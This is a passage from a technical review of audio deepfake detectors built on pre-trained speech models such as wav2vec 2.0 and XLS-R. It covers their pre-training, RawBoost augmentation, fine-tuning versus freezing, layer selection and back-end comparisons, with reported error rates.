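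a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of a key and m runs over all frames. As in graph attention, the new content of frame i is a weighted sum, here of the values. For the four-second clip this takes 201 × 201 = 40,401 weights, and the large model computes 16 such sets in parallel in every block. A small network then transforms each frame separately.

After the first transformer block, every frame can depend on the entire clip. The final output is a grid of 201 frames by 1,024 numbers. The row for the two-second mark describes the sound at that moment in the context of the whole clip, so if a detector gives weight to that row, the fault is not necessarily there. The transformer holds almost all of the model's capacity. In the large model, the seven convolutional layers have only about 4.2 million of the 317 million parameters.

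### Pre-training on hidden speech

During pre-training, wav2vec 2.0 hides parts of a recording and learns to identify what belongs in the gaps. The correct answers come from a quantiser, which replaces the 512 numbers of each frame with a code from a limited set. To form the code, the quantiser picks one entry from each of two codebooks and joins them. Each codebook has 320 entries, so there are 320 × 320 = 102,400 possible codes. The network learns the codebooks along with everything else.

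The masking step then replaces some of the frames that enter the Transformer with a single learned vector, the same for every gap. It picks 6.5% of the frames at random as starting points and hides ten frames from each. Because the spans overlap, about 49% of the frames disappear, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds. In the four-second clip that would be roughly 98 of the 201 frames. (The actual training crops for the large model last up to 20 seconds.)

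For each hidden frame t, the Transformer produces a vector cₜ from the surrounding speech. The contrastive loss compares it with the true code qₜ and with 100 distractors, which are codes from other hidden frames in the same recording:

L = −log [ exp(sim(cₜ, qₜ)/κ) / Σ exp(sim(cₜ, q̃)/κ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The sum runs over the true code and all the distractors q̃. Dividing by κ, which is set to 0.1, magnifies the differences between similarities.

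Suppose there are only three distractors, and the Transformer's vector has a similarity of 0.8 to the true code and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to the distractors. Dividing by 0.1 gives 8, 5, 3 and 1, and the exponentials are about 2,981, 148, 20 and 3. The true code's share of the total is about 0.946, so the loss is −ln 0.946, or about 0.06. If the 0.8 and 0.5 were swapped, the share would be about 0.047 and the loss about 3.1. Random guessing among 101 candidates would give a loss of ln 101, about 4.6. A second, smaller term in the loss encourages the network to use all codebook entries equally often.

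The quantiser is used only during pre-training. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which scaled the same method to 7 billion parameters and 4.3 million hours of speech, describes how users keep only the convolutional layers and the Transformer after pre-training.

This procedure uses only recordings of people as training data, so there is no synthetic speech to distinguish from real speech and no label for "real".

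The loss also does little to train the network directly to represent the kind of evidence a detector needs. All the distractors come from the same recording as the true code, so anything constant throughout the recording, such as the speaker's voice or the microphone, does not help to tell them apart. The same would apply to a vocoder trace that runs through a whole clip. Quantised targets also leave out details of the particular recording, such as speaker and background, and traces of synthesis are details of this kind. Baevski and colleagues chose them partly for this reason. When they used the continuous frames as targets instead, the network picked the right answer more often (78% of the time, up from 62%), but the word error rate in speech recognition rose from 7.97% to 8.58%. They attribute this to the extra detail, which makes the task easier without teaching the network anything general.

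The codes appear to track speech sounds. Baevski and colleagues compared them with recordings in which people had marked each phoneme (a basic speech sound, such as the vowel in "see") and found that many codes correspond mainly to one phoneme.

The Transformer receives the frames, not their codes, so detail can pass through the model even though the loss does not require it. Quantising the input as well raised the word error rate to 12.18%. Baevski and colleagues conclude that continuous inputs retain more information.

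### XLS-R, HuBERT and WavLM

XLS-R (Babu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. Its predecessor, XLSR-53, was trained on about 50,000 hours in 53 languages. The smallest XLS-R model has 317 million parameters, the same as the large wav2vec 2.0, and the other two have 965 million and 2.16 billion.

The training data is less varied than the number of languages suggests. Recordings of the European Parliament make up 372,000 of the hours, and audiobooks another 50,000. The rest is sentences read by volunteers (7,000 hours), YouTube audio (6,600) and telephone conversations (1,000). Most of the languages have less than 100 hours each. To compensate, Babu and colleagues sampled languages and collections in proportion to the square root of their size, so the parliamentary recordings appear about 19 times as often as the telephone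 calls instead of 372 times as often. The YouTube audio may include some synthetic narration, which the training does not distinguish from the other audio.

The extra data helped even when it didn't resemble the test speech. On telephone speech, the smallest XLS-R's word error rate was on average 1.4 points lower than XLSR-53's, although both had trained on the same telephone recordings.

HuBERT keeps the convolutional layers and Transformer of wav2vec 2.0 but changes the training target. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, used k-means clustering to sort all the frames into groups before training, then trained the network to predict the group of each hidden frame. For the first round they clustered mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact hand-designed summary of the spectrum's shape, into 100 groups. They then clustered features from a middle layer of the trained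 model into 500 groups and trained a new model on those labels. MFCCs are computed from magnitude spectra, so the first-round targets contained no phase, whereas the wav2vec 2.0 targets come from its own convolutional layers, which have access to phase.

WavLM predicts the same kind of target as HuBERT, but from corrupted input. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *WavLM*, mixed noise or a second speaker into less than half of a recording and trained the network to predict the labels of the original clean speech. The largest version was trained on 94,000 hours of audio from audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube and the European Parliament. Training on corrupted input should make the features less sensitive to noise, which would help a detector on poor recordings, but it might also make them less sensitive to faint traces of synthesis that resemble noise. Ali, Adupa and colleagues (2026) compared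 20 pre-trained models as detectors in *A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection*, and WavLM Large was still among the best, as was XLS-R.

| Model | Hours of speech | Languages | Parameters | Target for each hidden frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 960 or 53,200 | English | 95 or 317 million | Its own code, among 100 distractors |
| XLS-R | 436,000 | 128 | 317 million to 2.16 billion | Its own code, among 100 distractors |
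| HuBERT | 960 or 60,000 | English | 95 million to 964 million | Its cluster label |
| WavLM | 960 or 94,000 | English | 95 or 315 million | Its cluster label in the clean recording |

The training target seems to affect the later layers most. In *INSIDESSL*, Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026) measured how many independent directions the features use at each layer, and how much the features change when the audio has added noise, shifted pitch or blanked-out parts. Both measures stay steady through most of the network in the base versions of HuBERT and WavLM. In the base wav2vec 2.0, the features collapse towards a few directions near the last layer and become much more sensitive to these changes. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda suspect the quantiser but cannot rule out other causes. They did not test XLS-R, but their result is a reason to doubt that the last layer is always best for a detector.

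### What the convolutional layers learn

The first layer of wav2vec 2.0 filters the waveform directly, as the sinc filters in RawNet2 do, but its filters are 10 samples (0.6 milliseconds) long instead of 129. By the rule of thumb given for RawNet2, filters this short cannot separate frequencies less than about 1,600 Hz apart. Only the full stack of seven layers, which spans 25 milliseconds, could match the 40 Hz resolution of an ordinary spectrogram.

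Vieting, Schlüter and Ney (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor*, plotted how strongly each first-layer filter responds to each frequency. They compared these responses with those of a Gammatone filterbank, a conventional set of filters modelled on human hearing. Gammatone bands widen with frequency, much as mel bands do. The wav2vec 2.0 filters also pass bands of frequencies, but the bands are wider, their centres are spaced more or less evenly, and the filters let through a good deal of sound outside them. About 14% of the filters respond most strongly at 0 Hz and another 10% at 8 kHz, and several have more than one band.

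The filters looked much the same after pre-training on unlabelled speech and after ordinary training for speech recognition, so the contrastive loss probably contributes little to their even spacing. Even spacing puts more filters at high frequencies than mel spacing does, which could help a detector if vocoders leave traces there. The spacing becomes less even further up the stack. When Vieting and colleagues passed pure tones through all the layers, they found less even spacing than Choi and Yeo (2022) had concluded from a similar test in *Opening the Black Box of wav2vec Feature Encoder*.

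By the end of the stack, the features have a lot in common with a spectrogram. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) reports that, in models that take raw audio, either the last convolutional layer or the first Transformer layers correlate highly with mel features. It also cites work that replaced the convolutional layers with a much lighter unit fed with mel features, and the model performed about as well. A high correlation shows that the features contain most of the information in a mel spectrogram, but they could also contain more.

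De Cristofaro, Vitale and Vietti (2025), in *Evaluating the Representation of Vowels in Wav2Vec Feature Extractor*, compared the learned features with MFCCs by training simple classifiers to tell front vowels (as in "see") from back vowels (as in "too"). With the first layer's output, accuracy was 68%, barely better than the roughly 65% from always answering "front". It rose to 95.7% at the sixth layer and was 94.8% at the seventh, compared with 93.1% for MFCCs. The learned features did slightly better on this task, but they required much more training.

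There is no clear advantage in speech recognition either. In the 2023 study, a recogniser with the wav2vec 2.0 convolutional layers as its front end got 7.5% of words wrong on the harder test set, against 7.2% with mel features. Pre-training those layers and then freezing them gave 7.8%. *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR* (Vieting, Hilmes and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gap, 6.3% against 5.6%, with everything trained from scratch. In the same paper, a recogniser had an error rate of 6.0% when given spectra with phase and 5.9% without it. Phase apparently does little to help a network recognise words. It may help more in detecting fakes, but a pre-trained model starts from features that developed for something closer to word recognition.

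### Why a model of human speech might help to catch fakes

In *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*, Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022) expected the model to help, based on two hypotheses.

One hypothesis is that a broad model of human speech makes deviations from it detectable. One-class classification uses this idea by training a detector to learn the region that real speech occupies and reject whatever falls outside it. Such a detector would not need examples from every synthesiser, because it would not rely on any particular fault. If the hypothesis is right, fakes should be distinguishable from real speech in the features of a model that was never trained on fakes.

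The design of wav2vec 2.0 gives some reason to doubt that its features separate synthetic speech from real speech. Its loss trains the network to predict speech sounds from their context, and a good fake has the right sounds in the right order. Nothing in the training pushes unfamiliar audio away from familiar audio, so the network could easily map a synthetic vowel to nearly the same features as a human one. Real speech can also be unfamiliar, since a child on a bad phone line may sound less like the parliamentary speeches and audiobooks used in training than a clean synthetic voice does.

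The other hypothesis is that pre-training reduces overfitting to the six training synthesisers. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) attributes the failures of conventional front ends to such overfitting, arguing that they fit the vocoder signatures in their training data, whereas pre-trained models capture general properties of speech. On this account, the features give the back end a better starting point because they are already organised by sounds, speakers and recording conditions, so a small labelled set is enough to learn a rule that generalises. The features need not themselves indicate whether speech is real.

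The number of parameters matters less for overfitting if training on the labelled data changes them only slightly. This may explain why a network with 317 million parameters overfits less than AASIST, which has 0.3 million.

The two hypotheses are compatible but lead to different predictions. If pre-training mainly prevents overfitting, its advantage should shrink as the labelled data cover more synthesisers and recording conditions, and a detector would still need some fakes to learn from. If deviations from human speech are detectable on their own, a detector trained only on real speech should work.

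That second prediction is hard to test because many recent systems that model only real speech use a front end already trained on fake speech. *Trajectory Dynamics in Self-Supervised Learning Latent Space for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) presents one such detector, whose front end had been post-trained on more than 56,000 hours of genuine speech and 18,000 hours of synthetic speech. The paper acknowledges that the one-class description applies only to the part built on top of that front end.

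## From pre-trained model to spoofing detector

wav2vec 2.0 turns a four-second clip into a grid of 201 frames by 1,024 numbers, but no part of that grid marks the speech as real or fake. To get a detector, researchers have to attach a back end, train it on labelled recordings and decide whether the training may also change the pre-trained model. Tak and colleagues made these choices in 2022, and the drop in error was so large that many later detectors started from their design.

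Xin Wang and Junichi Yamagishi, who also worked on the 2022 system, had already replaced hand-designed features with wav2vec 2.0 and fine-tuned it. This reduced the EER by 68% on the ASVspoof 2021 LA task and 79% on the DF task, but it was still about 5%. The 2022 system added a stronger back end and data augmentation (training on distorted versions of the recordings).

### XLS-R in place of the sinc filters

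Tak and colleagues kept most of AASIST but replaced its 70 sinc filters with the smallest XLS-R model. A fully connected layer shrinks each frame from 1,024 numbers to 128, and the network treats the resulting 128 × 201 grid as an image, as AASIST does with the outputs of its filters. Pooling by three in both directions reduces the grid to 42 × 67. Six residual blocks and AASIST's graph layers then process it. The graph layers start from 67 time steps, 60 milliseconds apart, compared with 29 in the original AASIST.

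Each row of the image in this back end is a learned mixture of XLS-R features, whereas in the original AASIST it is a frequency band. *Watching the Wrong Thing*, an audit of two detectors posted on a forum, therefore argues that it is meaningless to ask which frequencies contain the evidence in this back end.

The other change concerns how the network collapses the grid into time nodes and frequency nodes. AASIST takes the largest absolute value along each row or column. The new layer computes a weight for every cell with two small convolutions, multiplies the grid by the weights and adds up:

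t = Σ_F S ⊙ W,  f = Σ_T S ⊙ W

where S is the grid, W holds the weights, and the sums run over the frequency axis F and the time axis T. This attention pooling lets many moderately suspicious cells contribute, and not only the most extreme one.

The team then trained XLS-R and the back end together on the clean ASVspoof 2019 LA training set, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a hundred times lower than for the sinc version. They used the Adam optimiser, which typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step. A pass through the 25,380 recordings in batches of 14 takes about 1,800 steps, so it typically shifts a weight by at most about 0.002. XLS-R thus changes slowly, which reduces the risk that it will overfit the six training synthesisers and lose what it learned from 436,000 hours of speech.

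### RawBoost

The augmentation method came from an earlier paper, *RawBoost* (Tak, Kamble and colleagues, 2021). It aims to imitate what telephone equipment does to a signal without needing recordings of noise or the codecs themselves. It works directly on the waveform and offers three kinds of distortion.

Convolutive noise imitates a channel that filters the sound and overloads slightly. The output is

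y[n] = Σⱼ gⱼ Σᵢ bᵢⱼ · (x[n − i])ʲ

where x is the recording, bᵢⱼ are the weights of a random filter, gⱼ is a volume setting and j runs from 1 to 5. For j = 1 this is the recording itself with up to five frequency bands cut out, each 100 to 1,000 Hz wide and centred anywhere between 20 Hz and 8 kHz. The other terms raise every sample to a power before filtering, which creates overtones. Since cos²θ = ½ + ½cos 2θ, squaring a 1 kHz tone produces one at 2 kHz, and the fifth power reaches 5 kHz. RawBoost turns these extra terms down by 5 to 20 decibels, to between 56% and 10% of their amplitude.

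Impulsive noise imitates clipping and faulty recording equipment. The software picks up to 10% of the samples at random and changes each one in proportion to its own value:

y[n] = x[n] + 2 · r · x[n]

where r is a random number between −1 and 1, usually close to 0. If r is 0.5 the sample doubles, and if r is −0.5 it becomes zero. Silence stays silent.

Stationary noise is a steady hiss. The software passes white noise through a random filter and adds it to the whole clip, with the speech between 10 and 10,000 times as powerful as the noise.

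The software draws new settings each time a recording is used in training, so the network rarely receives the same waveform twice. Users can also chain the distortions. The public code numbers the combinations, and later papers often give only the number. According to *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026), number 3 is stationary noise, 5 is convolutive plus impulsive noise, and 4 is all three.

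With RawNet2 on ASVspoof 2021 LA, convolutive noise followed by impulsive noise reduced the EER from 9.50% to 5.31%. Adding stationary noise as well gave 5.39%, which is unsurprising because that test set has no background noise. Impulsive noise was the most useful single distortion, at 6.09%. Additive noise from another toolkit, WavAugment, raised the EER to 13.38%. Tak and colleagues also list a spectrogram-based detector, trained with random filtering and a method of mixing training examples, that had an EER of 2.21%, so augmentation of this kind evidently does not need a raw-waveform network.

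### What each part contributed

Tak and colleagues trained each version of the 2022 system three times with different random seeds. The table gives the best run, with the average in brackets. RawBoost here means convolutive plus impulsive noise for LA and stationary noise for DF.

| Front end | Attention pooling | RawBoost | EER, 2021 LA | EER, 2021 DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinc filters | No | No | 11.47% (11.95%) | 21.06% (22.11%) |
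| XLS-R | No | No | 6.15% (6.46%) | 7.69% (9.48%) |
| Sinc filters | Yes | No | 8.73% (11.61%) | 23.22% (25.08%) |
| XLS-R | Yes | No | 4.48% (6.15%) | 4.57% (7.70%) |
| Sinc filters | Yes | Yes | 7.65% (7.87%) | 24.42% (25.38%) |
| XLS-R | Yes | Yes | 0.82% (1.00%) | 2.85% (3.69%) |

The best results on LA fall from 11.47% to 6.15%, 4.48% and finally 0.82%, while the averages fall from 11.95% to 6.46%, 6.15% and 1.00%. Attention pooling lowers the best result by 1.67 points but the average by only 0.31, so most of its apparent benefit on LA comes from one lucky run. It helps more on DF, where it lowers the average from 9.48% to 7.70%. The gains from XLS-R and RawBoost are much larger than the variation between runs.

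RawBoost also helps XLS-R far more than it helps the sinc filters. On LA, it cuts the average EER by about a third with sinc filters and by more than 80% with XLS-R.

| Condition | Sinc filters | XLS-R | XLS-R, attention pooling | XLS-R, attention pooling, RawBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transmission | 6.36% | 2.06% | 0.26% | 0.30% |
| Internet call, A-law codec | 6.76% | 3.31% | 1.19% | 0.58% |
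| Public telephone network | 15.64% | 19.09% | 7.84% | 0.56% |
| Internet call, G.722 codec | 7.85% | 2.79% | 0.77% | 0.67% |
| Undisclosed 1 | 6.37% | 3.18% | 1.02% | 0.52% |
| Undisclosed 2 | 10.40% | 7.55% | 4.97% | 0.81% |
| Undisclosed 3 | 12.39% | 4.63% | 2.89% | 0.98% |

The organisers did not tell entrants what the last three conditions were. On the telephone network, XLS-R alone had a higher error than the sinc filters, at 19.09% against 15.64%. Pre-training on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, including some telephone speech, did not make the detector robust to a phone line, but RawBoost did, and it left the result on untransmitted speech practically unchanged. The remaining error with XLS-R therefore came mostly from the channel, which RawBoost imitates. The sinc version had a high error even without transmission, which RawBoost could not fix.

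The DF results show the limits of augmentation. The basic sinc version had an EER between 17.6% and 24.7% under every compression setting, so its errors probably came from unfamiliar speakers and synthesisers, and RawBoost did not help. The kind of distortion also mattered. With the distortions chosen for LA, the XLS-R system had an average EER of 7.32% on DF, only slightly better than the 7.70% without augmentation. Tak and colleagues argue that stationary noise resembles the effects of compression, but they also seem to have chosen it because it worked best on the test data. If so, the 2.85% is somewhat optimistic for anyone who does not know in advance what will happen to the audio.

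Replacing AASIST and the residual blocks in the full system with one pooling layer, one graph layer and one linear layer raised the EER from an average of 1.00% to 1.19% on LA and from an average of 3.69% to 4.38% on DF. Even with this very simple back end, the fine-tuned XLS-R was far better than AASIST with sinc filters.

The paper calls the comparison with most earlier results unfair because nearly all other teams had trained only on the fixed ASVspoof data, whereas XLS-R was pre-trained on outside speech. The comparison therefore reflects the extra data as well as the better method. The paper suggests relaxing the rules, and ASVspoof 5 later included an open condition that allows pre-trained models. It also doubts whether a model this large could run in practical systems.

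### Frozen or fine-tuned

Fine-tuning updates more than 300 million weights on 25,380 recordings. The alternative is to freeze the pre-trained model and train only the back end. Hurt, O'Donnell and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Characterizing Frozen SSL Encoders and Backends for Cross-Domain Speech Deepfake Detection*, with the same training data, three seeds and no augmentation. They used XLSR-53, the predecessor of XLS-R, with AASIST as the back end. They also froze XEUS, a newer model with 577 million parameters, trained on more than a million hours of speech in 4,057 languages.

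| Test set | XLSR-53, frozen | XLSR-53, fine-tuned | XEUS, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 LA | 15.08% | 2.54% | 2.12% |
| ASVspoof 2021 LA | 26.09% | 11.75% | 10.93% |
| ASVspoof 2021 DF | 29.03% | 6.34% | 7.97% |
| In-the-Wild | 39.10% | 24.37% | 34.04% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 39.51% | 27.81% | 16.67% |

Fine-tuning XLSR-53 reduced the error on every test set, including those least like the training data, which suggests that fine-tuning on a small corpus need not hurt generalisation. The frozen XEUS did about as well as the fine-tuned XLSR-53 while training 0.39 million parameters instead of 316 million. But data overlap may have helped XEUS. Its pre-training data include VCTK and MLS, which supply much of the real speech in the ASVspoof sets, and it was clearly worse than the fine-tuned model on In-the-Wild, which does not draw on them. Hurt and colleagues reply that overlap alone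 cannot explain the ranking, because XLSR-53 was also trained on MLS and does much worse on ASVspoof 5. This weakens the case that overlap explains the result, but overlap may still have contributed.

The fine-tuned model's EER on In-the-Wild varied widely between seeds, from 18.93% to 31.37%. Hurt and colleagues also checked one run at three points in training and found that its error on the development set did not track its error on unfamiliar data. Results from a single checkpoint of a single run are therefore unreliable.

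Augmentation widened the gap between frozen and fine-tuned models in *Exploring WavLM Back-ends for Speech Spoofing and Deepfake Detection* (Stourbe, Miara and colleagues, 2024), which tested the smaller WavLM model on part of the ASVspoof 5 development set. Without augmentation, the frozen model had an EER of 6.78% and the fine-tuned one 6.41%. Adding background noise and echo raised the frozen model's EER to 8.78% and cut the fine-tuned model's to 3.37%. Adding codecs lowered the fine-tuned model's EER further, to 2.18%. A fine-tuned model can adapt its features to distortions, but a frozen model can't learn to ignore them, so augmentation only makes the back end's task harder. RawBoost, which had worked very well for Tak and colleagues, gave an EER of 28.91% here. Stourbe and colleagues do not explain why, and since these are single runs, the failure may come from their settings.

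A compromise is to fine-tune only some layers. In *Experimental Study* (2024), Kang, Han and colleagues kept the first m of the 48 Transformer layers in the billion-parameter XLS-R, froze the first n of those and fine-tuned the rest. On ASVspoof 2019 LA, the best combination kept 12 layers and fine-tuned three of them, with an EER of 0.22%. Keeping all 48 gave EERs from 0.65% to 9.72% when at least some were fine-tuned. With every layer frozen, the EER was never below 17.8%. They tried dozens of combinations once each and compared them on the evaluation set, so the exact best combination means little. The benefit of dropping the later layers is more believable, because every fine-tuned version with 12 layers did better than AASIST with sinc filters.

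### Which layers to read

The 2022 system reads the output of the last Transformer layer, which may have discarded evidence that earlier layers still hold. A detector can read a single earlier layer, or combine all of them in a learned weighted sum:

Oₜ = w₀zₜ + Σₗ wₗhₜˡ

where zₜ is the output of the convolutional layers for frame t, hₜˡ is the output of Transformer layer l for the same frame, and training sets the weights w.

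In *Representation Selective Self-distillation and wav2vec 2.0 Feature Exploration*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) froze XLSR-53 and trained back ends on one layer at a time. The fifth of the 24 layers was best with all three back ends, with EERs of 0.3% to 0.8% on ASVspoof 2019 LA, compared with 0.9% to 2.2% for the 17th layer. Frozen features can work well, at least on this test set, if they come from the right layer. The choice of layers may partly explain why frozen XLSR-53 did poorly in Hurt and colleagues' study, where the back end received the average of the last four layers.

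El Kheir, Samih and colleagues (*Comprehensive Layer-wise Analysis of SSL Models for Audio Deepfake Detection*, 2025) tested a weighted sum of frozen layers on several languages, and on songs and partly faked recordings as well as ordinary speech. They concluded that the lower layers carry the most useful features. In large models, the fourth to seventh layers received the highest weights, and the first 10 to 12 layers alone did as well as the full model or better.

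These weights were learned from one kind of data, however, and a layer that is useful there may not be useful elsewhere. Serrano, Duroselle and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection via Layer Selection and Fusion*, therefore trained a simple classifier on each layer of six frozen models, using the ASVspoof 5 training data, and tested on other collections. In every model, the error was high in the first layers, fell sharply and rose again towards the end. They also trained multi-head factorised attentive pooling (MHFA), a back end that uses all layers. It learns two weighted sums of the layers, one for weighting the frames and one for extracting information from them.

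| Frozen model | Best single layer | In-the-Wild: best layer | In-the-Wild: all layers | Average of four test sets: best layer | Average of four test sets: all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 6 of 24 | 5.6% | 9.8% | 10.6% | 9.4% |
| WavLM Large | 8 of 24 | 6.0% | 5.4% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| MMS (1 billion parameters) | 9 of 48 | 17.0% | 18.1% | 12.3% | 13.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 8 of 12 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 20.7% | 18.2% |
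| WavLM Base | 4 of 12 | 17.8% | 16.7% | 22.0% | 15.2% |
| BEATs (general audio) | 6 of 12 | 42.0% | 40.2% | 24.1% | 25.4% |

Reading all layers does not consistently hurt detection. Later papers cite the XLS-R result on In-the-Wild, 5.6% with a single layer against 9.8% with all layers, as evidence that it does. But XLS-R does better with all layers on the average of four test sets, and across the six models each approach wins three times. Serrano and colleagues also chose the best layer by looking at the test results, which favours the single-layer approach. Their data do support the conclusion that the useful layer lies in the first half or so of the large models, and that a detector using it can skip the layers after it.

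The most systematic attempt to choose layers is a 2026 study by Beheshti, Rostami and Chen, *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*. They froze XLS-R and summarised each clip by the mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum of every feature, giving 4,096 numbers per layer. For each layer, they trained an ensemble of 200 small decision trees on these summaries, using the 2019 LA training data. They then ranked the layers by average accuracy on six test sets. Layer 19 came first with 79.0%, followed by layer 6 (77.7%), layer 17 (76.5%) and layer 7 (76.4%).

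In the second stage, a small network takes only those four layers as input. For each layer, it learns which frames to weight most and reduces the weighted average to 512 numbers. It then joins the four results and classifies them. The network has 1.34 million trainable parameters, and XLS-R stays frozen. Over three seeds, the detector's EER was 4.94% on In-the-Wild, 3.23% on ASVspoof 2021 DF and 11.03% on the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set. An earlier detector that combined all the layers of the same frozen model had an EER of 6.90% on In-the-Wild.

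The exact choice of layers within the two regions mattered little. Seven other choices gave an average EER over five test sets of 4.69% to 5.15%, against 4.59% for the original four in the same single-seed comparison. Layers 6 and 19 alone gave 4.53%. Layers 1, 2, 23 and 24 gave 25.28%, but the 2019 development set did not reveal this failure, because that detector's error there was only 0.39%.

This is also the method's weak point, because it ranks layers on the same test sets used for the final evaluation. Beheshti and colleagues respond that layers 6 and 19 stayed in the top four whichever test set they left out, and that the EER was 0.86% on the ASVspoof 5 development set, which the ranking did not use. But that set lacks the adversarial filters that make the evaluation set hard. The ranking also does not transfer between models. The procedure picked layers 7 to 10 for WavLM Large, and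 layers 14, 17, 20 and 21 for XLSR-53. Lee and colleagues had found layer 5 of XLSR-53 best on a test closer to the training data. A team with a new model would therefore need several varied labelled collections to choose layers, and might benefit more from training on them.

### Low-rank adapters

Adapters are a compromise between freezing a model and changing all of it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, so the layer computes (W + BA)x. If W is 1,024 × 1,024, it has about 1.05 million weights. With a rank of 8, B is 1,024 × 8 and A is 8 × 1,024, so training adjusts only 16,384 weights and can shift the layer's output in at most eight directions.

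Beheshti and colleagues compare their system with one that puts such adapters in every attention head of XLSR-53 and another that fine-tunes all of XLS-R. All three teams trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA.

| | Frozen XLS-R, four layers | XLSR-53 with adapters | XLS-R, fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | 1.34 million | 3.59 million | 318 million |
| ASVspoof 2019 LA | 3.22% | 0.54% | 0.10% |
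| ASVspoof 2021 DF | 3.23% | 3.99% | 1.53% |
| In-the-Wild | 4.94% | 6.81% | 4.78% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 11.03% | 14.10% | Not reported |

Beheshti and colleagues conclude that freezing lowers accuracy on familiar data but improves robustness on unfamiliar data. The table doesn't quite support this, since the fully fine-tuned system is at least as good on all three test sets for which it has results. The adapter system also starts from an older model, XLSR-53. When Beheshti and colleagues used that model with their frozen method, the EER on In-the-Wild was 13.01%, about twice that of the adapter system. Adapters therefore look considerably better than freezing when the starting model is the same, but the adapter system also used a training procedure designed to encourage generalisation, and nobody has separated the two effects.

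### How much the back end adds

Researchers have proposed dozens of back ends for XLS-R. Some average the features and apply one linear layer. SLS learns a weight for each Transformer layer while also training XLS-R. The Conformer adds convolutions to Transformer blocks. Mamba carries a memory along the sequence, as an LSTM does, instead of comparing every frame with every other. AASIST uses graph attention.

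In *When depth is redundant*, Tran, Lolive and colleagues (2026) compiled results for many of these back ends, all using XLS-R as the front end and trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA. They also added their own back end, which has a single Transformer block.

| Back end | Parameters | 2021 LA | 2021 DF | In-the-Wild | Average of eight test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLS | 23.40 million | 2.87% | 1.91% | 7.46% | 8.16% |
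| Conformer | 3.82 million | 1.03% | 2.06% | 7.79% | 9.91% |
| Mamba, one design | 2.08 million | 1.78% | 1.51% | 5.12% | 6.30% |
| Mamba, another design | 1.94 million | 0.93% | 1.88% | 6.71% | 8.10% |
| Nes2Net-X (nested convolutions) | 0.51 million | 1.88% | 1.49% | 5.52% | 12.42% |
| AASIST | 0.45 million | 0.82% | 2.85% | 11.20% | 10.15% |
| One Transformer block | 0.48 million | 2.49% | 1.42% | 3.91% | 6.15% |

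The largest back end has 49 times as many parameters as the single Transformer block and does worse on average, so size does not help. Beyond that, the table is hard to interpret. Different teams trained these systems with their own settings, and the two Mamba designs differ by 1.8 points on average, about as much as many methods that are supposed to be different. The AASIST row also combines two detectors, since Tak and colleagues trained one with the distortions for LA and another with the distortions for DF.

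Tran and colleagues also tried one to four Transformer blocks in their own system. The EER on In-the-Wild stayed between 3.86% and 4.46%, with no trend. They then added a training penalty that pulls the output of the earlier blocks towards that of the last one. With two blocks and this penalty, a classifier using only the first block's output reached an EER of 3.36% on In-the-Wild and 5.70% on average.

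Back ends are easier to compare when the front end is held fixed, and in two such experiments a simple back end matched or nearly matched an elaborate one. On the fifth layer of frozen XLSR-53, Lee and colleagues measured EERs of 0.8% for a plain three-layer network, 0.4% for AASIST, and 0.3% for a layer that pools the mean and standard deviation of the frames with learned weights. Stourbe and colleagues compared MHFA, which has about a million parameters, with a weighted sum of layers followed by averaging and one linear layer, which has 1,551 (13 layer weights and 1,538 in the linear layer). On one set, the EER was 1.82% for MHFA and 1.89% for the simpler back end. On another, it was 1.13% for MHFA and 1.01% for the simpler one.

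The best back end can also depend on the pre-trained model. With frozen XEUS, Hurt and colleagues found that MHFA beat AASIST on all five test sets, by 6.3 points on ASVspoof 5. With frozen XLSR-53, AASIST did better on all five, though the two were nearly equal on ASVspoof 5. Replacing XLSR-53 with XEUS under the same MHFA back end cut the EER on ASVspoof 5 from 39.55% to 16.67%, a bigger effect than any change of back end in the study.

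### Size and cost

XLS-R is about a thousand times the size of the original AASIST. Its smallest version takes up about 1.3 gigabytes when stored as 32-bit numbers. Freezing it reduces the computation needed for training but not for detection, because every recording must still pass through the model. The four-layer detector of Beheshti and colleagues trains only 1.34 million parameters, but it must run 19 of the 24 Transformer layers to reach the last one it reads. A detector that stops at layer 6 skips three quarters of the 24 layers. The choice of layer therefore matters in practice even where it makes little difference to accuracy.

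Larger pre-trained models have not been reliably better. Kang and colleagues obtained EERs of 0.29%, 0.22% and 0.30% on ASVspoof 2019 LA with XLS-R models of 0.3, 1 and 2 billion parameters. These differences are too small to rank the models. In Serrano and colleagues' comparison, the billion-parameter MMS was worse on average than an XLS-R model with less than a third as many parameters. Models of almost the same size can also perform very differently. Hurt and colleagues tested WavLM Large and XLSR-53 with frozen weights and the same back end, and measured EERs of 9.73% for WavLM and 35.01% for XLSR-53 on ASVspoof 2021 DF.

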